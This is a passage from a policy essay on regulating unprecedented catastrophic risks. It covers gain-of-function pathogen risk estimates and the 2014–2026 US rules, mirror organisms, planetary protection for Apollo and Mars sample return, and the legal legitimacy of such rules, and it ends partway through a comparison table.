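In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk from making new, contagious influenza viruses. They multiplied three quantities:

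Expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

For the first, they used US reports of four infections in about 2,000 years of high-containment laboratory work, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, they took from models of disease spread a range of 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic was then:

- Low estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 laboratory-years
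- High estimate: 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about one in 1,000 laboratory-years

If about a third of the world caught the virus and 1% to 60% of those infected died, the pandemic would kill roughly 20 million to 1.4 billion people. If each year of work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting such a pandemic, the expected toll would be 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have about a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic.

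Fouchier replied in 2015 that the general record did not apply to laboratories like his. His staff used sealed cabinets and protective equipment, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could take antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an accident. Allowing for these precautions, he estimated that the work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

NIH also commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. Gryphon modelled accidents using a method similar to the probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor. It concluded that the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate reliably how often accidents would happen. It therefore mainly compared altered viruses with unaltered ones, and found that some changes, such as making a coronavirus more contagious, could greatly raise the risk, while others added little.

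| | Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) | Fouchier (2015) | Gryphon (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection | General US record: 0.2% per laboratory-year | Far lower, because of the precautions in his laboratory | Modelled, mainly to compare viruses |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5–60% | Further reduced by vaccination, drugs and isolation | Varies with the virus and the alteration |
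| Main result | One pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than one per 33 billion years | How much each alteration adds to the existing risk |

Fouchier's estimate is between about 3 million and 33 million times lower than the other pair's. Both estimates are of how often a pandemic would occur, so uncertainty about the death toll cannot explain the gap. Nearly all of it comes from different assumptions about how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it ten-million-fold only if they failed independently, as with a reactor's backup generators. If all seven failed together in one accident in 1,000, they could reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1,000.

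The SARS infections in Singapore and Beijing are examples of such a shared failure. Researchers who don't know they are handling a live virus won't take the drugs or isolate themselves, and they may not be working in the high-containment laboratory. That makes Fouchier's estimate very hard to believe. No laboratory has run long enough for a clean safety record to confirm so low a rate.

Fouchier had a fair point about the data, because none of the four US infections involved influenza. The record that Lipsitch and Inglesby used may overstate the risk at the most careful laboratories, but it may also understate the risk, since staff may not notice or report every infection.

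### From a pause to a prohibition

In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have handled live anthrax that they thought was dead, and the agency shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but that October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous to mammals.

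A 2017 framework ended the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a panel in the health department. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Critics complain that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan throughout the pause. NIH officials maintained that the pause didn't cover this work.

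In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy in response to COVID-19 and concern about the Wuhan experiments. The policy required special review of more studies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Funding agencies would still have decided which proposals needed the stricter review.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared to follow the abandoned rules. NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on 7 May and suspended 40 existing projects in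 July.

Almost nobody was satisfied with that list. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from the journal *Science*. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The list contained almost no projects on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime opponent of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu.

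The government missed its September 2025 deadline by more than ten months. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by its results instead of by a list of pathogens. Research on a biological agent falls within the definition if it seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

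1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. producing or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

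The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Harms short of a pandemic could qualify, such as a surge of patients that impairs the hospital system or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

The government will not fund research that meets the whole definition. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes but neither aims for it nor carries a substantial risk of it. The 2011 ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the prohibition, because the scientists were trying to make H5N1 spread between mammals. A study of how a virus naturally responds to a drug might only need review if resistance were a possible side effect.

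The policy sets the boundary without numbers. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if qualified scientists would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that turns reviewable work into prohibited work. The 1976 recombinant DNA rules, by contrast, set a numerical limit for weakened bacteria that scientists could check in the laboratory.

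The likelihood test also doesn't account for severity. An experiment with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an exceptionally dangerous virus might escape review because that outcome is highly unlikely, even though the risk could matter more than a likely but minor change.

### Review, certification and penalties

The scientist leading a project first judges whether the work might qualify and must confirm that judgement in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the work, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

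The funding agency sends these papers to a single independent review body serving the whole government. Its members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The body should normally answer within 90 days, and its answer is only a recommendation to the agency. It must publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists certified that their work was not potentially dangerous.

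An official at each institution must certify that every funding application is accurate, and the government will monitor compliance "under penalty of law". Grants and contracts must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

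A scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply even for failing to recognise and report an unexpected result. Losing NIH money for five years could be far worse than an ordinary fine for a university that depends on it.

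### Beyond the reach of federal money

A laboratory with no federal funding can still do the prohibited research. The policy only "strongly" encourages such laboratories to adopt similar controls, and warns that not doing so may affect their chance of getting federal money later. Institutions that already receive federal life-science funds must look for dangerous work that they support with private money and report it every year, but the policy does not forbid that work.

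The policy's first footnote acknowledges this limit, stating that stopping all such research by US organisations requires "additional statutory action". According to the Congressional Research Service, no general federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The main exception, the Federal Select Agent Program, governs who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including in private laboratories, but its list might not include a new virus.

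A U.S. Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would go further by establishing an independent review board by law. The bill reached the full Senate's calendar in September 2025. But it too deals with federal funding, so it would not cover privately funded research.

The prohibition also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign organisation or country of concern. A scientist may use software to design a dangerous virus, but the restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology.

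### Objections and the government's case

Even scientists who want tighter control dislike how vague the policy is. Lipsitch said its possible effects ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the government intended to discourage all infectious-disease research. She also pointed out, according to Huxiu, that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

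The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but warned that halting research in the policy's broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) which gap in the existing safeguards the new board would fill.

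The government answers that funding agencies had a conflict of interest. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that they had in effect been judging their own work, and the history of the 2017 panel lends his argument some support. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one standard will replace several complex and subjective ones, and that the policy does not prohibit essential vaccines and treatments.

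The claim to clarity is less convincing because so much depends on the term "substantial risk". The White House had also criticised earlier policies for relying on self-reporting, yet the new process still starts with scientists judging their own proposals. Audits and the threat of losing all funding make dishonest answers riskier, but they may also lead cautious institutions to drop harmless studies whose classification is uncertain. NIH has already stopped some antibody research that did not use the pathogens directly.

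The agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Both deadlines had passed by the end of November 2026, although the policy elsewhere allows 180 days for the guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint a responsible official. In autumn 2026, NIH stated on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that the flagged projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. NIH was also consulting on a wider biosafety policy to replace the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA.

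### Mirror organisms

A footnote to the first of the seven prohibited outcomes states that making a biological agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms", which have never existed.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Its molecules would fit one another but would not fit many of those in ordinary living things.

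Chemists have already built mirror-image proteins, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA. Making a complete mirror bacterium would be far harder, and in 2024 nobody could yet build even an ordinary bacterium from non-living components.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away but feared that it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Their argument had several steps:

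- **Immune defences might miss it.** Immune cells recognise many microbes by molecules of a particular shape. They also cut foreign proteins into fragments to trigger a fuller response, and the enzymes that do this work poorly on mirror proteins.
- **Natural enemies might not control it.** Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and many microbes that eat bacteria could not digest one.
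- **It might still find food.** Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror bacterium could use them.

If all of this were true, the bacterium could multiply in a body or in soil with little to stop it. The authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

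Laboratory evidence supports parts of this account. In a 1993 experiment, the natural form of a small bacterial protein provoked antibodies in animals, but its mirror image did not. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on glycerol, so a mirror version plausibly could too.

Sceptics doubt that mirror bacteria would cause a catastrophe. Most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong form for a mirror bacterium, so it might grow too slowly to cause disease or compete with natural microbes. Some immune defences may also work regardless of handedness. Certain natural peptides kill bacteria by breaking their outer membranes, and chemists have found that mirror-image versions of these peptides kill ordinary bacteria about as well. That suggests the natural peptides could damage a mirror bacterium. The scientists who issued the warning replied that someone could engineer the organism to eat common sugars,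 and that partial defences might not be enough.

Rowe and Martin tested the tumour-virus fear in mice, but nobody can settle the argument about mirror bacteria that way, because the decisive experiment would require the organism itself. Scientists can test mirror proteins, sugars and cell-wall fragments on immune cells without making anything that reproduces. Such tests could show that one step of the argument is wrong, but not that a whole mirror bacterium would be harmless, since living bacteria evolve and can respond to their surroundings.

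Some scientists consider a ban premature while mirror organisms are still so far from being made. They also worry that a ban would hinder research on useful mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which might therefore make longer-lasting drugs. The 2024 warning supported continuing that research. The US policy names only the creation of mirror organisms and does not specify how close to a living cell a project may come. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins, could help to manufacture drugs but would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

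According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026. For now, the cost and difficulty of building a mirror cell may restrain private laboratories more than the American funding condition does.

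## Reasoning from ignorance: organisms from other worlds

Nobody has found life on another world, so scientists cannot say what a Martian organism would be made of, whether it could survive on Earth or what it would do here. Even so, more than 100 states have joined a treaty that obliges them to protect Earth from extraterrestrial matter.

### How the duty arose

The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg began raising the problem of contamination soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. At first he worried mostly that a rocket hitting the Moon or Mars could leave microbes there, and that scientists might then never learn what had been there before. In February 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences called for care in planning such missions. COSPAR, the international committee on space research founded in October 1958, took up the question.

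Lederberg discussed the danger to Earth in a 1960 article in *Science*. He thought a new human disease extremely unlikely, because microbes that cause disease are closely adapted to their hosts. But he noted that the lack of shared evolution could also be a danger, because human defences evolved against Earth's microbes and might not recognise an organism built from different molecules. Scientists made much the same argument about mirror bacteria in 2024.

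The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a more alarming warning in 1962, when he described a remote possibility that astronauts could bring back organisms capable of destroying life on Earth (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). Sagan and others drew on the history of epidemics, in which explorers had carried measles and smallpox to peoples with no immunity. The analogy is weak, because those diseases were already adapted to human beings.

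Also in 1962, a group of scientists advised NASA, the US space agency, to quarantine returning astronauts, spacecraft and samples. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Apollo missions, reports that the advice had little effect on NASA's plans. The danger seemed remote, and nobody at the agency represented the life sciences.

States accepted a legal duty on contamination a few years later, in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A United Nations declaration of 1963 had called on them to consult one another before space activities that might harmfully interfere with those of others, but it did not mention contamination. The new duty placed no burden on most governments, since only the United States and the Soviet Union were then sending spacecraft to other worlds.

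### A vague duty and the detailed rules beneath it

The duty in Article IX applies even without proof that extraterrestrial life exists. The article does not define "harmful contamination" or "adverse changes", set a limit or create an inspectorate. States may request consultations about another state's plans, but only over harmful interference with activities in space, so a country worried about its own farms or public health might not be entitled to request them.

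The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) explains that ratification made these obligations part of US law and that they cover both private and government missions. Lawyers disagree about whether a court could enforce them against a company without further legislation.

COSPAR and the space agencies supply the detail:

| Source | Whom it binds | What it requires for samples from Mars |
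|---|---|---|
| Article IX | States that have joined the treaty | "Appropriate measures" where necessary |
| COSPAR policy | Nobody, unless a government or agency adopts it | Containment until the samples have been tested or sterilised |
| European standard | European Space Agency (ESA) projects that adopt it | A numerical limit on the chance of a release |
| NASA directive | NASA, and its contractors where their contracts include it | A reviewed argument that containment is sufficient |

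COSPAR (2026) calls its current policy voluntary but also states that everyone operating beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls". The space agencies give this requirement its practical force. ESA's policy, for example, requires its missions to comply with COSPAR's guidelines.

The rules on compensation are firmer. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it causes on Earth, regardless of fault and without a cap, whereas the US law on nuclear accidents limited what victims could recover. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, a 2012 study for ESA, notes that contamination from a returning capsule could count as damage by a space object, but a later leak from a laboratory might not. In that case, victims could not rely on automatic liability, though the state could still be responsible for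 breaching Article IX.

### The Apollo quarantine

The Moon landings were the first practical test of the duty. A chronology published by the National Academies records a meeting between NASA and the US Public Health Service in July 1965. The meeting recommended that NASA build its planned lunar laboratory only if it accepted responsibility for containing the astronauts and everything they brought back.

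NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. The astronauts were to stay in isolation for three weeks while technicians exposed animals and plants to lunar dust. A committee with members from the health, agriculture and interior departments oversaw the precautions. On 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, NASA also published a regulation that allowed it to detain anyone exposed to extraterrestrial material. Violators could face a fine or prison.

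The laboratory was not ready. In December 1968 inspectors listed 140 deficiencies, and during a rehearsal the following March, containment failed in every laboratory in the building. One expert proposed testing the completed facility with a live, highly infectious microbe. NASA managers objected, and the oversight committee advised against it because an escape could have made thousands of people ill.

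NASA created the largest breach deliberately. It originally planned to lift the sealed capsule onto a ship with the crew inside, but decided that the astronauts might suffocate or drown. It chose instead to vent the cabin during the descent and open the hatch at sea, so any lunar microbes could have reached the air and the Pacific Ocean. The rules also allowed doctors to move a seriously ill astronaut to a hospital, even though the illness might have been a lunar infection.

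More breaches followed in Houston. A technician got lunar dust on his bare hand, protective gloves tore, and a leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid.

The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) judged the Apollo quarantine a failure. It concluded that if the lunar samples had contained lethal microbes, Earth would have been infected in two places, the Pacific and Houston. The council blamed the rushed schedule, some poor management and the staff's lack of motivation. Many of them were sure that the Moon was sterile and could see that the splashdown had already broken containment, so they left many breaches unreported.

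The historian Dagomar Degroot added evidence from NASA's archives in a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports his finding that officials knew lunar germs could pose an improbable but existential threat. Failures at the laboratory exposed 24 workers, who then had to quarantine, and the public heard little about these failures. Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked successful "only because it was not needed".

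NASA's choice at splashdown is easier to defend than what it told the public. Drowning was a known danger, and few scientists expected to find life on the Moon. But shortly before the launch, NASA had assured the public that it was taking all precautions, which was untrue.

The quarantine covered the first three crews to land on the Moon, those of Apollo 11, 12 and 14. Tests found no lunar organisms, and NASA ended the quarantine in 1971, before Apollo 15. It removed the detention regulation in 1991. NASA thus relaxed its rule after examining the material it had feared, though some of the results were confusing. Plants grew faster in lunar dust, while bacteria exposed to one sample died. Scientists also found a common human bacterium in a camera that Apollo 12 had retrieved from an old lunar probe. They thought it had survived on the Moon, but it may have come from their own laboratory.

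### Restricted Earth return

COSPAR puts every mission that brings material back to Earth in its Category V. If scientists agree that the target has no life of its own, the return is unrestricted and needs no containment. All other returns are restricted, including every return from Mars.

A restricted mission must "break the chain of contact" with the other world. Everything that touched that world or its dust must be sterilised or sealed before it reaches the Earth–Moon system, including the outside of the sample container, which could carry dust even if the seals worked perfectly. COSPAR also prohibits a destructive impact on return.

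On Earth, scientists must keep the sample contained until they have either sterilised it by a proven method or tested it for life and biological hazards. Both options are difficult. Sterilisation methods were developed for life based on water and carbon. Most microbes in nature do not grow under laboratory conditions, so failing to grow anything from a sample would not show that it was lifeless. COSPAR acknowledges that a universal hazard test might not be credible unless scientists first look for evidence of life in the sample.

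A space agency may also have to abandon a sample that cost it billions of dollars, without proof that it contains anything alive. The spacecraft must not return to the Earth or the Moon if the containment appears to have failed and sterilisation is impossible. The same applies if new evidence changes the return from unrestricted to restricted and the crew or controllers cannot ensure that it is safe.

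For asteroids, comets and icy worlds, COSPAR uses six questions to decide whether a return is restricted. Does most of the scientific evidence indicate that:

1. the body never had liquid water?
2. it never had an energy source that life could use?
3. it never had enough organic matter, or other suitable carbon, to support life?
4. it has been hotter than 160°C since its water disappeared?
5. it has received enough radiation to sterilise Earth life?
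6. equivalent material already reaches Earth naturally, for example in meteorites?

Containment is necessary if the answer to all six questions is "no" or "uncertain". An uncertain answer is therefore treated as a "no", but one well-supported "yes" removes the need for containment. The United States and Japan have both brought back asteroid samples as unrestricted returns.

### One chance in a million

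A Martian organism could do widespread harm only if it were in the sample, escaped, survived, reproduced, spread, and then caused disease or displaced other species. Engineers can estimate the chance of an escape, but nobody has the data to estimate the chances of the other steps. The European standard therefore limits the chance of a release and does not state the chance of harm.

Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, sets out the rule. The probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle at least 0.01 micrometres across must be no more than one in a million during the first 100 years after launch from Mars. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

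The size limit is based on life on Earth. In the late 1990s it was 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest known cells. The 2012 European study lowered it to 0.01 micrometres because biologists had since found smaller microbes and the group also wanted to cover viruses, the smallest of which measured 0.017 micrometres. The rule became much stricter although nobody had learned anything new about Martian life. Engineers who cannot meet the new limit may ask reviewers to accept a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, which is still too small to hold any known free-living microbe.

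The probability has a weaker basis. The European Science Foundation traces "one in a million" to a 1973 US notice on risks small enough to ignore. Regulators elsewhere copied the figure, though some applied it to the risk per year and others to the risk over a lifetime. The foundation's study group found the figure almost impossible to justify but kept it because governments and the public widely accepted it.

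The group also had to decide how much precaution to require. It rejected a rule banning any activity that might cause serious harm until the activity's supporters showed that it posed no appreciable risk. Nobody could show that for Mars, so the rule would have cancelled the mission. The group could not require staying below a level known to be harmless either, because nobody knows of one. It chose to require the best available technology, with the numerical limit as a backstop if that technology proved inadequate.

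The 2025 review kept the limit. The reviewers considered live organisms very unlikely in the samples that NASA and ESA planned to collect, because the rover could not drill deep enough to reach material shielded from radiation, but they still found no grounds for relaxing the precautions. They also questioned an earlier reassurance that microbes from extreme environments do not cause human disease, since some might harm people with weak immune systems. If scientists confirm signs of life on Mars before a sample comes back, the reviewers want an immediate reassessment.

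### Why tests alone cannot prove it

Suppose the true chance of a release is exactly one in a million. The chance of completing *n* trials without a release is then (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance is lower, engineers must run enough successful trials to bring this figure down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

That is about three million trials without a failure, which would take about 8,200 years at one a day. Each trial would also have to reproduce the whole mission, from sealing the container on Mars to storing the sample on Earth.

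The European Science Foundation found sensors too unreliable to verify such a low probability directly, so engineers divide the claim into parts that they can test, using fault trees like those for reactors. Aircraft designers do something similar. European regulators wanted failures of an aircraft's systems to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic faults, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per hour. They acknowledged that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

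For a Mars mission, the main routes to a release include:

- dust left on the outside of the capsule
- a hole made by a tiny meteoroid on the way home
- a break-up in the atmosphere
- damage on landing
- an escape during transport or from the laboratory

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers allow leaking seals a quarter of the total, or one in four million. They fit two seals, each of which fails one time in 2,000:

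1/2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/4,000,000

Confirming the failure rate of one seal takes about 6,000 successful trials instead of three million. But a single cause could make both seals fail, as it could a reactor's backup generators. If one in 100 seal failures had a cause that also defeated the other seal, the pair would fail about one time in 190,000, more than five times the limit for the entire mission. NASA tries to reduce this problem by requiring layers of containment that work in different ways.

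In 2004 the capsule bringing solar wind particles back from NASA's Genesis probe crashed in Utah because its parachute never opened. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from Mars?* (2023) reports that the switches meant to sense the atmosphere all had the same fault: the designers had put them in backwards. The design review, the verification process and a special final review all missed the mistake. The capsule that NASA later planned for Mars samples was designed to survive a hard landing without a parachute, which avoids the fault that destroyed Genesis. Opponents of the mission found the lack of a parachute alarming.

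The laboratory may be the hardest part to justify. The European Science Foundation thought that human error or a deliberate act there was the most likely cause of a release, and the 100-year period appears to cover storage as well as the flight. At the 0.2% yearly infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for high-containment laboratories, the risk from a single year would be 2,000 times the one-in-a-million limit. A Mars laboratory would handle much less material and could rely more on sealed cabinets, but the European limit concerns the escape of one tiny particle, which may happen much more easily than the infection of a worker.

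### The meteorite argument

Critics of these precautions point out that asteroid impacts blast rocks off Mars, and some land on Earth as meteorites. By 2023 scientists had identified at least 175 of these meteorites. The critics argue that if Mars has dangerous microbes, they have already reached Earth without causing any known disaster. David Paige, a scientist on NASA's Perseverance rover mission, told the Bulletin that this history made him think the risk was not very high.

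The argument depends on whether meteorites are equivalent to the samples a spacecraft would bring. Only strong rock tends to survive the violent launch from Mars, so nearly all known Martian meteorites formed from molten rock, whereas scientists looking for life prefer softer sediments that formed in water. Most meteorites also spend hundreds of thousands of years or more in space, exposed to radiation, while a spacecraft would make the trip much faster and protect its cargo.

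Some microbes might survive the slower journey. Michael Daly and his colleagues dried and froze *Deinococcus radiodurans* and exposed it to intense radiation. They estimated that such a microbe could survive for hundreds of millions of years beneath the Martian surface. Opponents of sample return can cite this estimate to argue that a sample might contain something alive, but it also makes it more plausible that meteorites have already delivered living microbes to Earth.

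The lack of a known disaster is only modest evidence of safety, because nobody could tell whether a Martian microbe had contributed to an extinction millions of years ago. Still, the argument from natural transfer carries weight for hardy organisms in ordinary Martian rock. A joint US–European committee relied partly on it in 2019, when it recommended unrestricted return for samples from Mars's moons, which collect debris from the planet. COSPAR accepts the same reasoning in its sixth question but does not apply the questions to Mars itself.

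The biosafety expert Rocco Casagrande gave a different reason for reassurance, telling the Bulletin that the ability to infect people is a highly evolved trait and that laboratories studying Earth's own pathogens are far more dangerous. This argument works well against a Martian plague but less well against a microbe that competes with Earth's microbes for food and never needs a host. Chester Everline, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, objected that confidence in a lifeless Martian surface rested on scientific consensus instead of direct evidence.

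Some opponents want scientists to study the samples on a space station or a Moon base instead. That would not satisfy COSPAR's policy by itself, because COSPAR treats the Earth, the Moon and everything in orbit around them as one environment. If it treated the Moon as separate, people and equipment returning from there would need quarantine too.

### Private missions and NASA's own rules

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires states to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". A government therefore cannot avoid the duty by leaving a Mars mission to a private firm, but it needs domestic law to control the firm.

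US law does this only in part. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches and re-entries, and can refuse a payload that endangers public safety or conflicts with the country's international obligations. No agency has clear general authority over what a company does between launch and re-entry. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising these activities.

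Supervisors also need to know what is on board. In 2019 a privately funded Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out. An American foundation had added them without telling the lander's operators. The tardigrades posed no danger to Earth, but the incident showed how easily undeclared biological cargo could get past supervisors.

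NASA has some influence over private missions because it can offer them equipment, data and deep-space communications. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021) requires anyone who accepts this help to make "reasonable efforts" to follow measures like COSPAR's. A company that needs nothing from the government can avoid this requirement, just as it can avoid the funding conditions on biological research.

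The 2021 directive also replaced NASA's more prescriptive instructions for its own missions with performance-based rules, under which engineers choose their methods and show that the result is safe enough. For a restricted return, they must prepare an assurance case, a structured argument with its evidence and assumptions laid out for independent reviewers. NASA presumes that the samples are hazardous until reviewers have considered a safety assessment.

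For restricted returns, the directive calls for an "appropriate risk posture", which officials must define for each mission, rather than a numerical limit on releases. This approach suits a hazard that nobody can measure, and it avoids treating an arbitrary number as proof of safety. But it leaves more room for budget and schedule pressure, which weakened the Apollo quarantine. The NASA official in charge of the mission negotiates the safety process with the agency's safety chief. A 1977 presidential directive on experiments that might cause large-scale environmental harm also gives federal authorities outside NASA a say before the samples land.

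The 2021 directive had an expiry date of 24 September 2026. It is unclear whether NASA has renewed or replaced it.

### The first samples may go to China

The joint NASA–ESA mission may never fly in the form that Europe's reviewers assessed, because Congress declined to fund the existing NASA programme in January 2026. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams of Martian material in about 2031.

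China is a party to the Outer Space Treaty, and Chinese experts sit on the COSPAR panel that maintains the policy. The mission's scientists have said they will follow the policy. But COSPAR's section on restricted returns contains no equivalent of the one-in-a-million limit, and the European figure does not bind China.

Tianwen-3 is also designed to drill about two metres down. Scientists generally think any surviving Martian life is more likely to be underground, sheltered from radiation. Europe's reviewers based their low estimate for the NASA–ESA samples partly on the lack of deep drilling, so that estimate does not apply to the Chinese samples. China will have to decide for itself what containment is good enough, and Article IX gives other states no power to approve or stop the return.

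## What gave these rules their authority

Fear of a penalty explains only some of the compliance with rules against disasters that have never happened. American reactor owners obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) partly because it can shut down their reactors, but Chinese scientists have promised to follow a policy on Mars samples that no court could enforce against them. Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" for the reasons people have to accept a rule apart from fear of a penalty.

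Legitimacy here has three parts: legal power, acceptance and results. The sociologist Max Weber argued that people in modern states obey officials who act under valid law, so a rule-maker needs the legal power to act. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), David Beetham objected that legality is not enough, because people must also be able to justify the rule by beliefs they share and must show some consent to it. The rule therefore needs acceptance from both the people it binds and the people the danger threatens. Fritz Scharpf distinguished government by the people from government for the people and argued that the second depends on solving problems effectively, so a rule also needs results that justify its burden.

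Results are the hardest source of authority to demonstrate when a catastrophe has never been observed. The NRC can't point to the meltdowns it prevented, so it relies more on its legal powers and public acceptance than a road-safety agency with annual accident figures does.

### The legal power to act

Germany's constitutional court examined this power in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). A farmer living within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor had sued to revoke its licence. The law required operators to take every precaution necessary in light of current science and technology, and a lower court thought parliament should have been more specific.

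The constitutional court disagreed. It held that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should have nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens' lives and freedoms so deeply. But the legislature could leave the required level of safety open, since fixed rules might lower safety as knowledge advanced. The worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. Citizens still had to accept a "residual risk", because nobody could rule out accidents with absolute certainty. If unexpected developments cast doubt on the policy, the legislature might have to reconsider it.

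After Fukushima, Germany's legislature shortened the lives of the country's reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016) gave the legislature wide freedom to judge the hazard, ruling that it could speed up the phase-out without any new findings about the danger. The court looked more closely at the burden on the owners and found that the law treated two of the companies unreasonably, because it kept them from using much of the electricity output they had been promised.

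In the United States, the reactor rules rest on a statute, while the rules on recombinant DNA and enhanced pathogens rest mainly on the government's power to attach conditions to its funding. Officials could use that power without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

### Seven conditions compared

Several other conditions might explain why people accepted these rules. The four regimes met them unevenly:

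| Condition | Reactors | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | Samples from other worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism of harm | Yes | Yes, but largely untested at first | Yes | In outline, with no known organism |
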